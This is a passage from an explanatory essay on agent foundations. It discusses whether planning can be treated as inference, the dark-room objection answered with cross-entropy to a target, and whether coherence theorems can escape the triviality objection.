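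Passing the target distribution backwards from outcomes to actions gives the wrong plan if done literally. Suppose three actions lead with certainty to outcomes A, B and C respectively, and the actions are equally likely beforehand. If we give the outcomes their target probabilities and infer which action caused them, the actions get probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, whereas an expected utility maximiser would always take the first.

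Uncertain outcomes make the error worse. Suppose the agent can choose either B for certain or a gamble that yields A or C. Only the gamble can yield A or C, so the backward inference gives it their combined target probability, 0.755, whether the gamble yields A half the time or once in a million. Conditioning on success, the method discussed under control as inference, has a similar fault.

A planner has to forecast the outcomes of each action and compare the actions' expected utilities. Even with this correction, part of Ruthenis's analogy holds. In a problem with several steps, the usual planning method starts from the final outcomes and works back, assigning each earlier state the value of the best action available there. Inference can use the same causal network and backward order, but it passes back likelihoods, whereas planning passes back expected utilities and takes a maximum at each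 choice.

Ruthenis also borrows the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable as far as possible while keeping the information it carries about another. On this view, an agent compresses its observations into a world model, then compresses a desired state of the world into a plan it can carry out with its limited actions. The limit on what a choice between two actions can reveal is an example of the second bottleneck. Ruthenis acknowledges that a literal causal mirror would have to be at least as large as the universe, and would run into infinite regress if it modelled itself or other agents modelling it. The proposal therefore depends on a theory of approximation that researchers have not yet found.

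In a review posted under *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Leon Lang wondered whether an agent could merge modelling and planning into one objective. The agent would first predict the world it wants, then act to make the prediction come true. He asked whether this is what people mean when they say humans only predict the world, and why such a human wouldn't sit in a dark room, where everything is predictable.

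Cross-entropy to a fixed target answers the question about the dark room. If the room counts as outcome C, its entropy is zero, but its cross-entropy to the target is 2.408 nats, the worst of any option in the running example, because the target gives C little probability. Merging the target with the agent's forecasts is harder to defend, because an agent that expects A with probability 0.665 whatever it does has no reason to prefer one action to another. To plan, it also needs accurate forecasts of what each action would cause, kept separate from the target.

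Both proposals assume that the agent has a world model. They describe how an agent with a causal model might use it, so they aren't evidence that a successful agent must have one.

### Coherence theorems

A coherence theorem says that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must in some sense be wasting opportunities. The money pump is the best-known argument of this type. Ruthenis reports Wentworth's speculation that the real coherence theorems are still undiscovered and may rest on probability theory or information theory. Ruthenis suggests starting the search with the link between planning and inference.

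Any such theorem has to avoid the triviality objection, for instance by letting utility depend only on where the agent ends up. Suppose the agent chooses between a first room that offers A or B and a second that offers only B. It goes to the second room, but would take A if it were in the first. Its choice of room implies that B is at least as good as A, and the choice it would make in the first room implies that A is at least as good as B. A utility function over final outcomes therefore fits this policy only if it gives A and B the same value.

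If utility depends only on the final outcome, an agent's decisions at different times have to be consistent with each other. This restriction suits steering distant parts of the world, which requires many earlier choices that all serve the same result.

The example assumes that outcomes have utilities and that a policy should maximise them, then works out which policies do so. A coherence theorem is supposed to derive the utilities from something weaker, such as an unwillingness to waste resources, so the example assumes most of what such a theorem would have to prove. It gives an observer a test for long-range utility maximisation but no reason to expect that capable systems will pass it.

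Restating the problem in terms of codes doesn't remove the assumption, because the same policies qualify. The triviality objection applies again if the observer may choose the code after watching the system.

An observer could fix the code in advance by using the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of each state. Changing the programming language then changes each length by at most a constant, which limits the observer's freedom. But the constant may be larger than the differences that matter, and the code favours states that are simple to describe. An empty lot may be simpler to describe than a house, so building a house could make the description longer.
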